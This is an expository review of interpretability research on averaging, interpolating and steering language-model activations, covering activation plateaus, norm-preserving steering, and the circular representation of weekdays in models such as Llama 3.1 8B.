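*Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) avoids averaging the noise, but its method takes more computation. It starts from 1,000 random latents for a prompt such as "cat" and averages the activations they produce in a middle layer of the network, where directions correspond roughly to meanings. Inserting that average into the network often gives inconsistent images, because other connections carry information around the layer. The method instead adjusts each latent until its own activation is close to the average, removes one step of noise, and repeats this for the first 10 of 20 steps. The latents converge on one sharp picture of a typical cat after about ten hours of computation on a single graphics card. The average serves only as a target, and the network still computes its activations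 from actual latents. For words with separate meanings, such as "crane", the method first sorts the images into clusters and computes one average for each.

### Norms in language models

Length loss also affects some blends of vectors in text generation. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) describes a method for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. The method blends the mask's vector with a combination of the predicted tokens' vectors. A linear blend would be too short, so the method uses slerp and then rescales the result to the mask vector's norm.

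Activations in ordinary language models, by contrast, have no fixed length like √L to restore. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured residual-stream norms in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three quarters of the way through the models, the norm at the last token of a prompt had a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of its mean in Llama and Qwen, and 53% in Gemma. For noise latents with 16,384 numbers, the figure is about 0.6%. The norm varied far more across all the tokens of a prompt, partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen has an unusually long vector.

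Activations also have a large part in common, as the experiments with mean-centring showed, so averaging shortens them less than it shortens noise latents. Suppose each activation consists of a common part of length 80 and independent variation of length 60 at right angles to it. Its norm is then √(80² + 60²) = 100. The average of two such activations has a norm of about 91, and the average of very many has a norm of about 80, so averaging reduces the norm by at most a fifth.

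But stretching the average back to 100 would not make it a typical activation. The common part would grow from 80 to 100, and the independent variation, which distinguishes one sentence from another, would still be zero. Stretching works for random noise because the average of random latents still points in a random direction.

### Direction for the concept, length for fluency

*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) reports that the direction of an image latent matters more than its length for what the decoded picture shows. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the same idea in their seven language models with four data sets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. They trained linear probes on the full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Rescaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point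 in all 28 combinations of model and data set. Probes on the length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

The first result is more convincing. Rescaling the activations barely reduces the probes' performance, which shows that a linear probe can recognize these concepts without the length. This held even in Gemma, where norms vary most, although the probes there were weaker and hardly recognized truthfulness. The second result, that the norm alone does badly, is weaker evidence because most single numbers taken from an activation would probably do badly too.

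If direction carries the concept, it seems natural to steer by rotating an activation and keeping its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva write the steered activation as

y = β · r · (γs + √(1 − γ²) · v).

Here r is the original norm, s is the concept direction (a mean difference scaled to length 1), and v is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. After steering, γ is the activation's cosine similarity with s, and β scales the norm. When β = 1, steering only rotates the activation. The experiments varied γ and β and measured the change in the intended behaviour, such as the share of positive texts, and the change in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and is given here as a multiple of its value without steering.

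| Cosine with the concept (γ) | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 / +2.03 | 1.10 / +1.59 | 1.11 / +1.15 | 1.12 / +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 / +6.53 | 1.71 / +6.03 | 1.69 / +6.20 | 1.69 / +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 / +6.65 | 7.98 / +6.72 | 6.88 / +7.10 | 6.21 / +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 / +2.34 | 151.8 / +3.45 | 107.2 / +3.94 | 83.5 / +4.83 |

(In each cell, the first figure is the average perplexity ratio and the second is the change in the intended behaviour in percentage points.)

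At the strongest setting, raising the norm by 20% cut the average perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8 (about 1.6 in the 70-billion-parameter model), and the largest norm gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs. The intended behaviour changed much less, by at most 2.5 points across the whole range of β. Keeping the norm constant is therefore not the safest choice when steering is strong.

The practical gain is smaller than the factor of 1.8 suggests. A model is useless for most purposes at either 83.5 or 151.8 times its normal perplexity, and steering this strongly produced less of the intended behaviour than γ = 0.5 did. At γ = 0.5, the longer vector reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.3, and at γ = 0.3 it made almost no difference. The best β under strong steering may be higher than 1.2, the largest value tested.

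Unlike ordinary steering, rotation shrinks the rest of the activation as it adds the concept. For example, suppose an activation has length 1 and is at right angles to the concept, and the target is γ = 0.7. Rotation keeps the total length at 1, so the original content shrinks to √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71. Adding 0.98 of the concept direction reaches the same angle but leaves the original content at full length, which raises the total norm to 1.4. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the added amount separately for each token so that both methods reached the same angle, addition had much lower perplexity than rotation at high strengths and preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

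They suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, so a strong concept displaces the context unless the vector grows. A higher norm may instead help simply by weakening the effect of the later layers' response to an unusual direction. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so the next step receives the same input whatever β is. But when the step adds its output to the residual stream, the same output turns a long vector less than a short one.

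Preserving the norm was not always harmful. When the same steering vector was added to every token's activation, restoring each activation's original norm afterwards made little difference to the results. Another method also preserved the norm but turned every activation by the same angle, and its perplexity was much higher at high strengths. So how far each activation turns matters as well as its length. These results all come from steering at one layer per model, and the best combination of angle and norm may differ at other depths.

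## Between two prompts: plateaus and sudden switches

When researchers interpolate between two single activations from a language model, the model itself produced both endpoints, so only the points between them are in doubt. Along the path from one endpoint to the other, the model's prediction often stays almost the same for a long stretch and then switches suddenly.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described these flat stretches, called activation plateaus, in the small version of GPT-2. They rotated an early-layer activation in a random direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the change in the model's predictions. For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change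 immediately.

### Fifty steps between two last words

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between prompts that differ only in the last word. In one dissimilar pair, "The house at the end of the street was" is followed by "very" or "in", and the most likely next words are "quiet" and "a" respectively. In one similar pair, a dusty book gives off a cloud of "mist" or "dust".

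They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last position after the first layer, which gave the vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) patched in at that place, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. If F(X) is the residual stream after the last layer when X is patched in, the output distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

They plotted the relative distance, d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output moved away from its starting point at a constant rate, the plot would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

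In Qwen2-0.5B, the three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave two flat stretches with a sharp jump between them, while the three pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space contains stable regions where the output hardly changes. In their interpretation, dissimilar prompts lie in different regions and similar prompts lie in the same one.

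The evidence is better for the dissimilar pairs. A flat stretch at the end of a curve shows only that the output stays equally far from the first prompt's output, not that it has reached the second's. But the difference between the model's scores for the two predicted words followed much the same curve, so the jump was a switch from one prediction to the other. The straight lines are harder to interpret because dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1. A straight line could mean a tiny change within one region or a large, gradual change across the space.

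Janiak and colleagues also took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and recorded the steepest slope of each curve. At a slope of 10, the output would cover the whole distance in a tenth of the path. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different tokens, while pairs below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token. Janiak and colleagues see this as support for a link between the regions and meaning, but many of the low-slope pairs were unrelated passages that both ended in "the" or "they". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so the regions may reflect that token more than the meaning of the passage. The earlier tokens also always come from the first passage, so even at α = 1 the model processes only the last token of the second passage, and does so in the first passage's context.

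### Model size, training and Gemma

The median curve over the 1,000 pairs was steeper in larger models, both in the Qwen2 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in OLMo (1 and 7 billion). In untrained OLMo models the curve was almost straight, and it became steeper as training progressed, so the plateaus are learned rather than an automatic result of the architecture. The curve stopped changing earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

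Training could steepen the median curve by sharpening the boundaries between regions or by adding new regions, so that more pairs have a boundary between them. To look at this, Janiak and colleagues coloured a flat slice through three activations according to which of the three outputs each point most resembled. Early in training the colours blended smoothly, and later they formed solid patches with narrow borders. A few slices also seemed to show one region splitting into two. A commenter on the forum version of the paper suggested that the growing stability within regions might be error correction, and that regions split as the model learns subtler distinctions. The suggestion about splitting is consistent with the results for the larger Qwen2 models, where the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less.

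When the researchers patched the vectors in after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, rather than right after the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. They rotated activations at constant length instead of moving along a straight line, which may explain the difference. If A is much shorter than B, the activation's direction changes mostly near A on a straight path, so the jump is likely to come early. Gemma's activations vary unusually widely in length, at least in later layers, which could make the jumps come at many different places. The median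 curve would then be smooth even if each individual curve were steep.

### Where the plateaus come from

Experiments in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, trace the plateaus to the layers after the interpolation. The prompts again differed only in the last token, and the interpolation kept the vectors from becoming too short. With each layer after the interpolation, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary steeper. Interpolating at an earlier layer and measuring after the last layer also made the boundary steeper. The effect depends mostly on the number of layers between interpolation and measurement, although early layers contribute somewhat more than late ones.

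Either the attention heads or the feed-forward networks (MLPs) could cause the plateaus. To find out which, the researchers froze one kind of block at a time, replacing its output at every layer with the average over all steps of the interpolation so that it could no longer respond to the changing input. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the feed-forward networks eliminated the plateaus. The plateaus also persisted in a version of the model without layer normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block.

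The last experiment measured the sensitivity of the feed-forward networks, meaning how much their output changes when their input changes slightly. Sensitivity was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary. The peak was broad in early layers and narrow in later ones, because the earlier layers had already moved most intermediate points close to one end or the other. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect mainly to the feed-forward layers in newer models.

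No single layer has to do much. Suppose that t is a point's position between the two endpoints, at 0 and 1, and that every layer moves it to

3t² − 2t³.

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 in place and moves every other point towards the nearer endpoint. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, so after five layers it has almost reached 0. The slope at 0.5 is 1.5 for one layer and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 for five.

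### What a midpoint's output can mean

In this example, only a point at exactly 0.5 stays halfway. A real boundary can lie anywhere along the path, so the output at the midpoint may match that of one endpoint. Suppose a researcher patches in the average of the two "house" activations and the model predicts "quiet". With slightly more weight on the second activation, the model might have predicted "a", so the result does not show that the second activation contributed nothing, or that the average represents something the two prompts share. A mixed prediction at the midpoint is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that the boundary passes through that point. The researcher has to run the model along the whole path to tell these cases apart.

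The same problem arises when interpolating between averages. Finlayson and colleagues computed centroids for English and Chinese Wikipedia text in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then removed the preceding text and rotated single activations in the direction from one centroid to the other. The path crossed two regions of low sensitivity, one where the model's next token was English and another where it was Chinese.

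If steering works by moving an activation from one such region to another, the right strength should differ from token to token, because a fixed vector will sometimes stop short of the second region or overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the least sensitive point of the second region. They compared this with the best fixed strength on 10,000 tokens of English web text:

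| Choice of steering strength | Chinese next token | Clearly not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Least sensitive point for each token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.)

On new Wikipedia text, the advantage over the fixed strength was about one percentage point or less. But the method chooses its strength from sensitivity alone, without checking which language the model produces, so the result is better evidence for the regions than a plot of their shape. In a smaller demonstration with Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at only the first token of a response into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

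### Sums of a few features

The superposition theory of how models store concepts implies that most midpoints should not be valid inputs. It holds that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, and that each activation is the sum of the few features active at the time. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest about 100 active features out of some 20,000. The possible activations then fill only a small part of the space. For example, with eight feature directions in three dimensions and two features active at a time, all activations lie on a limited number of planes through the origin. The midpoint between points on two different planes usually lies on none of them.

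How far the midpoint is from a typical activation depends on how many features the two activations share. If both have 100 active features and 80 are the same, their midpoint has 120 features, 40 of them at half strength, which is not far from normal. If they share none, the midpoint has 200. A point a tenth of the way along the path also has 200, although the second activation's features are still weak there. Most of the path between unrelated prompts should therefore be off-distribution, so it is puzzling that the output stays so stable there.

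Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because they expected networks to correct errors. Features in superposition cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces weak false readings of others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress weak readings. This would also suppress the second activation's features near the start of the path, which would explain the plateaus. It does not fully explain the sudden switch, because halfway along the path both sets of features are at half strength, and the network could in principle respond to both or neither.

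In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan objected that the plateaus don't require superposition. He argued that a model that answers correctly must be insensitive to small variations in its inputs, but need not be consistent around random vectors that it never encounters. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not settle whether superposition exists, but replied that Chan's argument doesn't explain how a model becomes so insensitive.

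If real activations were just sums of a few features, artificial sums should have plateaus around them too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested this with sums of features from a sparse autoencoder and found that these sums lacked the plateaus seen around real activations. Either the autoencoder's features are not the ones the model uses, or real activations combine features in ways that the artificial sums did not reproduce.

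Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested another prediction of the error-correction theory. A network that suppresses noise but preserves features should respond sooner to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several. They computed mean differences for concepts such as gender, wealth and programming languages, and measured how far they had to rotate an early-layer activation towards each one before the output changed substantially. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of a push along the two directions, and let x₀ and y₀ be the push that each direction needs on its own. The push reaches the edge of the plateau when

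(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either one alone, so the single directions are not special. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger push. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for mean differences between concepts, 2.19 for sparse autoencoder features and 2.02 for random directions. Differences between randomly paired activations also gave 2.02, so the shared concept matters, not just that the directions come from activations. The result for mean differences held in all six models.

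The effect is small for two directions, since an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, or about 5% more at p = 2.3. If the same formula held for 100 equally sensitive directions, the increase would be 35%. Moving towards an unrelated prompt changes many features at once, so the effect may explain part of the stability along the path, but hardly all of it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the plateaus could arise because the model has learned general robustness, or because it returns activations to a curved surface on which natural ones lie.

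Experiments by Finlayson and colleagues suggest how an off-distribution vector could still produce a sensible output. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. On a circular path between two real activations, sensitivity rose to a peak that separated two stable regions, while pairs of random vectors usually lay in one shared region. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from random ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98.

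Real activations generally grow longer as they pass through the layers, but the random vectors shrank at many layers. After several more layers, their growth approached the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a gradual return to the regions where natural activations lie. A midpoint between two prompts might return in the same way, but these vectors were random samples, not midpoints. A normal rate of growth also doesn't prove that a vector has become natural in other respects.

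### Blends of two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that blended inputs have a meaning for the model, though not one that people would recognize. They interpolated between token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The six models they tested included Llama 3 8B and two generations of Gemma.

In one experiment, Marro and colleagues replaced the noun in a question with a blend of "apples" and "bananas". As the blend shifted from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to whether it was red moved smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed yes. When asked for the blend's most common colour, several models answered "red", then "green", then "yellow". Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas.

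Simpler explanations are possible. Apples and bananas are both fruits, so a model that treated each blend as either apples or bananas would still call every blend a fruit. "Green" is a plausible colour for both apples and unripe bananas, so it could become the most likely answer where "red" and "yellow" are both unlikely.

A larger test used 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions about each pair, with 40 steps of interpolation. About 59% of the cases were usable, because the two versions of a question had to contain the same number of tokens. On average, the answer's probability changed 6.2 times as fast at its steepest point as it would have if it had crossed its full range at a constant rate. This ratio was 5.0 for Llama 3 and 9.3 for Phi 3, so many transitions were fairly abrupt.

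Turning scores into probabilities produces some steepness by itself. If the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" changed at a constant rate from −5 to 5, the steepest change in probability would be about 2.5 times the average. For that ratio to reach 6.2 in this way, the difference would have to run from about −12 to 12. This suggests that the network itself often contributes to the steepness.

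These results are compatible with plateaus, because a transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors and even a very steep switch is gradual if the steps are small enough. The more informative result is that in 21% of cases (32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2), the probability of "yes" or "no" at some intermediate point fell outside the range between its values at the two ends by at least 0.05. A blend can therefore have an effect that neither word has, and Marro and colleagues point out that simple interpolation between the two answers can't explain this. This doesn't necessarily mean that the blend has its own meaning, since an unusual input could also make the model less confident in both answers or make it produce something other than "yes" or "no".

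Another of their experiments gives better evidence that an intermediate input can have an intermediate meaning. They changed a token's "duration", the weight that attention heads give it in their sums, which is normally 1. When they repeated the word "apple" four times, asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned and gradually reduced the weight of all four words, Llama 3's answer passed through 4, 3, 2 and 1. On 200 counting tasks, the six models produced on average 2.7 times as many of the expected numbers as they would have if their answers had never changed. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 1 (1.3 times) than in Llama 3 (3.6 times). The method doesn't blend any vectors, since each word keeps its embedding and only its weight changes.

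## Days of the week: across the circle or around it

The days of the week are a better test of interpolation than "mist" and "dust", because nothing in particular lies between those two words and the midpoint of their activations is hard to interpret. Wednesday and Thursday come between Tuesday and Friday, so a researcher who moves an activation from Tuesday to Friday can check whether the model's answer passes through those days. Several language models also arrange the seven days in a circle, so the activation can move either straight across the inside or around the edge.

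### A circle that models use

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Position on a map may be reducible, because latitude and longitude could vary independently and would then count as two features. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the possible values of the other. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by direction and examined what each group contributed to the activations. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle, and another had the months. The days group ranked ninth for irreducibility among 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

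Such a circle could be a by-product of the training text. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that "Monday" appears more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days. A model can also have the circle without being able to calculate with days. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143.

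Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by intervening at the token for the starting day. They trained a linear probe that maps the activation to a circle of radius 1, on which day number k belongs at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

They then moved the circular part of the activation to the point for a different day and replaced the rest with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as patching in the whole activation from a question about that day. They computed the new point from the formula rather than copying it from another activation, so two coordinates were enough to set the day the model started from.

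They also tried points inside and outside the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle, so a point well inside the circle could still represent a day.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B counts forward through days and months by ordinary addition, not by turning around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. When they patched the part of the activation that carries the sum from the prompt "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Patching in the opposite direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition takes place around layer 18 at the last position of the prompt, where the circle does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. So the circle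 can identify the day or month in the question, and later the answer, even though the model does the addition elsewhere.

### Fifty steps from one day to another

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and worked at layer 28 of 32, at the position where the model is about to answer. Their procedure had four steps:

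1. Record the activations for all 49 questions and reduce them to 64 principal components, the directions along which they vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives seven centroids.
3. Fit a periodic cubic spline through the centroids. This is a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces, and it passes exactly through each centroid.
4. Take 50 points between two centroids, either on the straight line or along the curve. Insert each point into the model on 16 different questions and average the resulting probabilities.

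Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the probability moved to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, words other than days were together more probable than any single day.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve, this time through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

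D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. For every point on a path, the researchers measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve, and then added up these distances.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers and used an optimizer to search for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line. They compared the resulting path with the fitted activation curve, using an R² that would be 1 if every point lay on the curve.

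| Task | Unnatural output, straight / curved path | Match with the activation curve, straight line / path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 / 2.42 | 0.23 / 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 / 5.21 | 0.24 / 0.47 |

In the letters task, the answer is the letter one or two places after a given letter. In the ages task, it is the age of someone a few years older than another person. Neither sequence returns to its start, so their curves are open. The curved path gave more natural outputs in all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

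The reverse test is the more surprising of the two, because many different activations can produce the same output. The target outputs included the days in between, so the optimizer had to leave the straight line, but it could have ended up farther from the fitted curve than it did, at least for days, months and letters.

Two further experiments used other kinds of curves and surfaces. In one, the researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a long random walk through them, so that it learned which nouns were neighbours. They fitted a curved surface through the averages for the 25 points. Moving along the surface changed the model's horizontal or vertical position on the grid without much effect on the other, while straight paths again produced jumps.

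The other experiment used a small network that predicts the next frame of a video in which a car climbs out of a valley. On the straight path between two positions, the car in the predicted frames became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path it drove smoothly up the hill. A car's position is continuous, so here the intermediate values certainly exist. The pictures are better evidence than the numbers, because the "output" used to calculate the numbers was a set of probabilities computed from an activation's distances to points on the fitted curve, so a path along the curve was almost bound to look natural.

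### What the curve adds to the averages

The figures for unnatural output are best read as sums over the 50 points of each path, as the paper's appendix describes. The main text defines the measure as an average, but only a sum gives plausible values for ages. The straight paths between days have a total of 0.93, or about 0.019 per point. An output split evenly between Tuesday and Friday would be about 0.35 (−log √½) from the nearest natural output, so fewer than three such points would account for the whole total. Most of the straight path gives ordinary outputs, as one would expect from two plateaus with a sudden switch between them.

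The measure also does not detect skipped days. If the output jumped from a normal "Tuesday" to a normal "Friday", every point would lie on the output curve and the total would be zero. The evidence for teleportation therefore comes from the plots of the probabilities, while the measure mainly reflects how long the output stays mixed.

Another advantage of the curve is that it is drawn through averages. The Wednesday centroid is the average of activations from which the model was about to answer "Wednesday", so inserting it should produce "Wednesday" whatever path leads there. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the Wednesday and Thursday centroids, while the straight line passes through only the two at its ends. A zigzag of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same four centroids as the curve, so comparing the two would show how much the bend between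 neighbouring days matters.

For neighbouring days, it probably matters little whether the path goes across the circle or around it. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbours is only 10% of the radius inside the edge, compared with 78% for Tuesday and Friday. The arc is 3% longer than the straight line between neighbours and 38% longer between Tuesday and Friday. *PersonaManifold* (2026) shows the same effect for the personas a model can adopt, where straight and curved paths nearly coincide if the surface is locally flat. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used the ratio of the curved and straight distances to measure distortion. The distortion varied between concepts, and curved steering had its clearest advantage over straight steering where it was strong.

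Besides the shape of their paths, the two interventions differed in how much of the activation they changed. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components of each question's activation, while steering along the straight line replaced the entire activation. This should hardly matter for days. Forty-nine activations differ from one another in at most 48 dimensions, so if the principal components were computed from those questions alone, they capture every difference between the questions. The ages task has 909 questions, so there the straight path may have lost information that the curved path kept.

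Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the activation curve correlate with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for days and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlate less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for days, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The correlations near 1 show that the values have the same order and similar spacing on both curves, but not that the curves have the same shape. If the letters are evenly spaced along both curves, for example, C and Q are fourteen steps apart on each, and the correlation is perfect however the two curves bend.

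In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested the weekday curve independently in four models. They picked random points on the curve, blended each into a model's activations while it responded to an unrelated request, and had another model judge the response. The score, out of 2, combines whether a day appears naturally, whether the text is fluent and follows the request, and how many different days appear across all responses. They compared the curve with flat subspaces centred on the average activation for all days.

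In Gemma 3 27B, the curve scored 1.93, higher than any other method, including a plain request to mention a day. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 1.71, lower than all five flat subspaces (1.75 to 1.81) and the plain request (1.86). A flat subspace includes the inside of the circle, so staying on the curve evidently isn't necessary to get Llama to mention a variety of days. However, the test did not require the days to be in any order, and the curve did best in the original experiments at producing them in order.

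Appapogu and colleagues also fitted curves with some of the days left out. A curve fitted without Wednesday would be a good test of whether the points between Tuesday and Thursday represent Wednesday. The scores fell only slightly, from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma 3 27B and from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama, but we can't tell from them whether the missing days appeared in the responses.

All of these curves require someone to label the examples and supply or recover their order, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need labelled centroids.

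### The midpoint of Tuesday and Friday

The straight line leaves the edge of the circle and crosses the empty interior, but a calculation on an ideal circle shows that this does not fully explain the jumps.

Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and that the model scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position. The score is the activation's distance from the centre multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the day. Tuesday and Friday are three steps of 51.4° apart, so their midpoint is cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. At the midpoint, Wednesday and Thursday each score 0.22 × cos(25.7°) ≈ 0.20, and Tuesday and Friday each score 0.22 × cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.05.

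So on an ideal circle, the straight path from Tuesday to Friday also passes through Wednesday and Thursday. Tuesday has the highest score for the first 36% of the way, Wednesday up to the midpoint, Thursday up to 64% and Friday after that. Wednesday and Thursday together take up a little over a quarter of the path, compared with two thirds of the arc. The experiment in Mistral's layer 5 also gives reason to expect this, because the answer followed the angle even at points inside the circle, with the rest of the activation replaced by an average.

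For the straight path to jump, the days must differ in some other way too. Suppose that each day also has a component of its own, of length s, at right angles to the circle and to the components of the other days. The midpoint contains half of Tuesday's component and half of Friday's, which adds s²/2 to the scores of those two days and nothing to the others. Tuesday and Friday then win if

0.05 + s²/2 > 0.20,

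which is the case once s exceeds about 0.55.

| Day | Circle only | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Friday | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Monday and Saturday | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sunday | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

With s = 0.8, Wednesday and Thursday never have the highest score on the straight line, and the answer switches directly from Tuesday to Friday halfway along. The curve still produces all four days because it passes through the Wednesday and Thursday averages, which include those days' own components.

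A plot would not reveal these components. With s = 0.55, the seven points form a perfect circle in their first two principal components, which account for 86% of the variance between days. Each of the other four accounts for only about 3%. A researcher who saw this ring could easily conclude that its empty middle caused the jumps.

The same model also suggests why words that are not days appear halfway along the straight line. At Tuesday, the score for Tuesday is at least 1, and on the arc between Wednesday and Thursday, the higher of those two days' scores is always at least 0.90. A word with a constant score of 0.5 would score lower than the top day at all of these points, but higher than every day at the midpoint of the straight line.

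This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of Llama, whose last layers do more than take dot products. Those layers could also cause a sudden switch by pushing intermediate activations towards one end or the other, as they do between two prompts. The calculation shows only that a circular arrangement alone would not make the straight path skip Wednesday and Thursday.

### Seven spokes

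The curved path produces the days in order, and the probabilities change smoothly along it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argue that the days are still seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. On their view, the smooth change does not show that the model represents a continuum of positions, with something like "Tuesday and a half" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

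The smooth path is weak evidence for a continuum. A spline has no gaps by construction, and a small enough step along it always causes a small change in the output. The days appear in order because the curve passes through their averages in that order. To show that the space between two days means something, we would want to find ordinary text that produces activations there, and to see an effect on the model that fits a value between the two days.

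Gupta and colleagues first looked at how sensitive a later layer is to small changes in an earlier activation. This sensitivity tends to be low on the plateaus around real activations, and it should be about the same all the way round the ring if every position there is a normal state for the model. They fitted the curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and moved the activation of the day's token around it in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, so a plot of the change looks like a staircase with seven steps.

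They chose ordinary sentences because the arithmetic questions push the model to name a day, which might itself force the output into seven categories. Day names get 74% of the next-word probability in the arithmetic questions and 2% in the ordinary sentences. The staircase also appeared with the arithmetic questions when they intervened at the day's token in layer 2. The change was smooth when they intervened at the answer position in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked.

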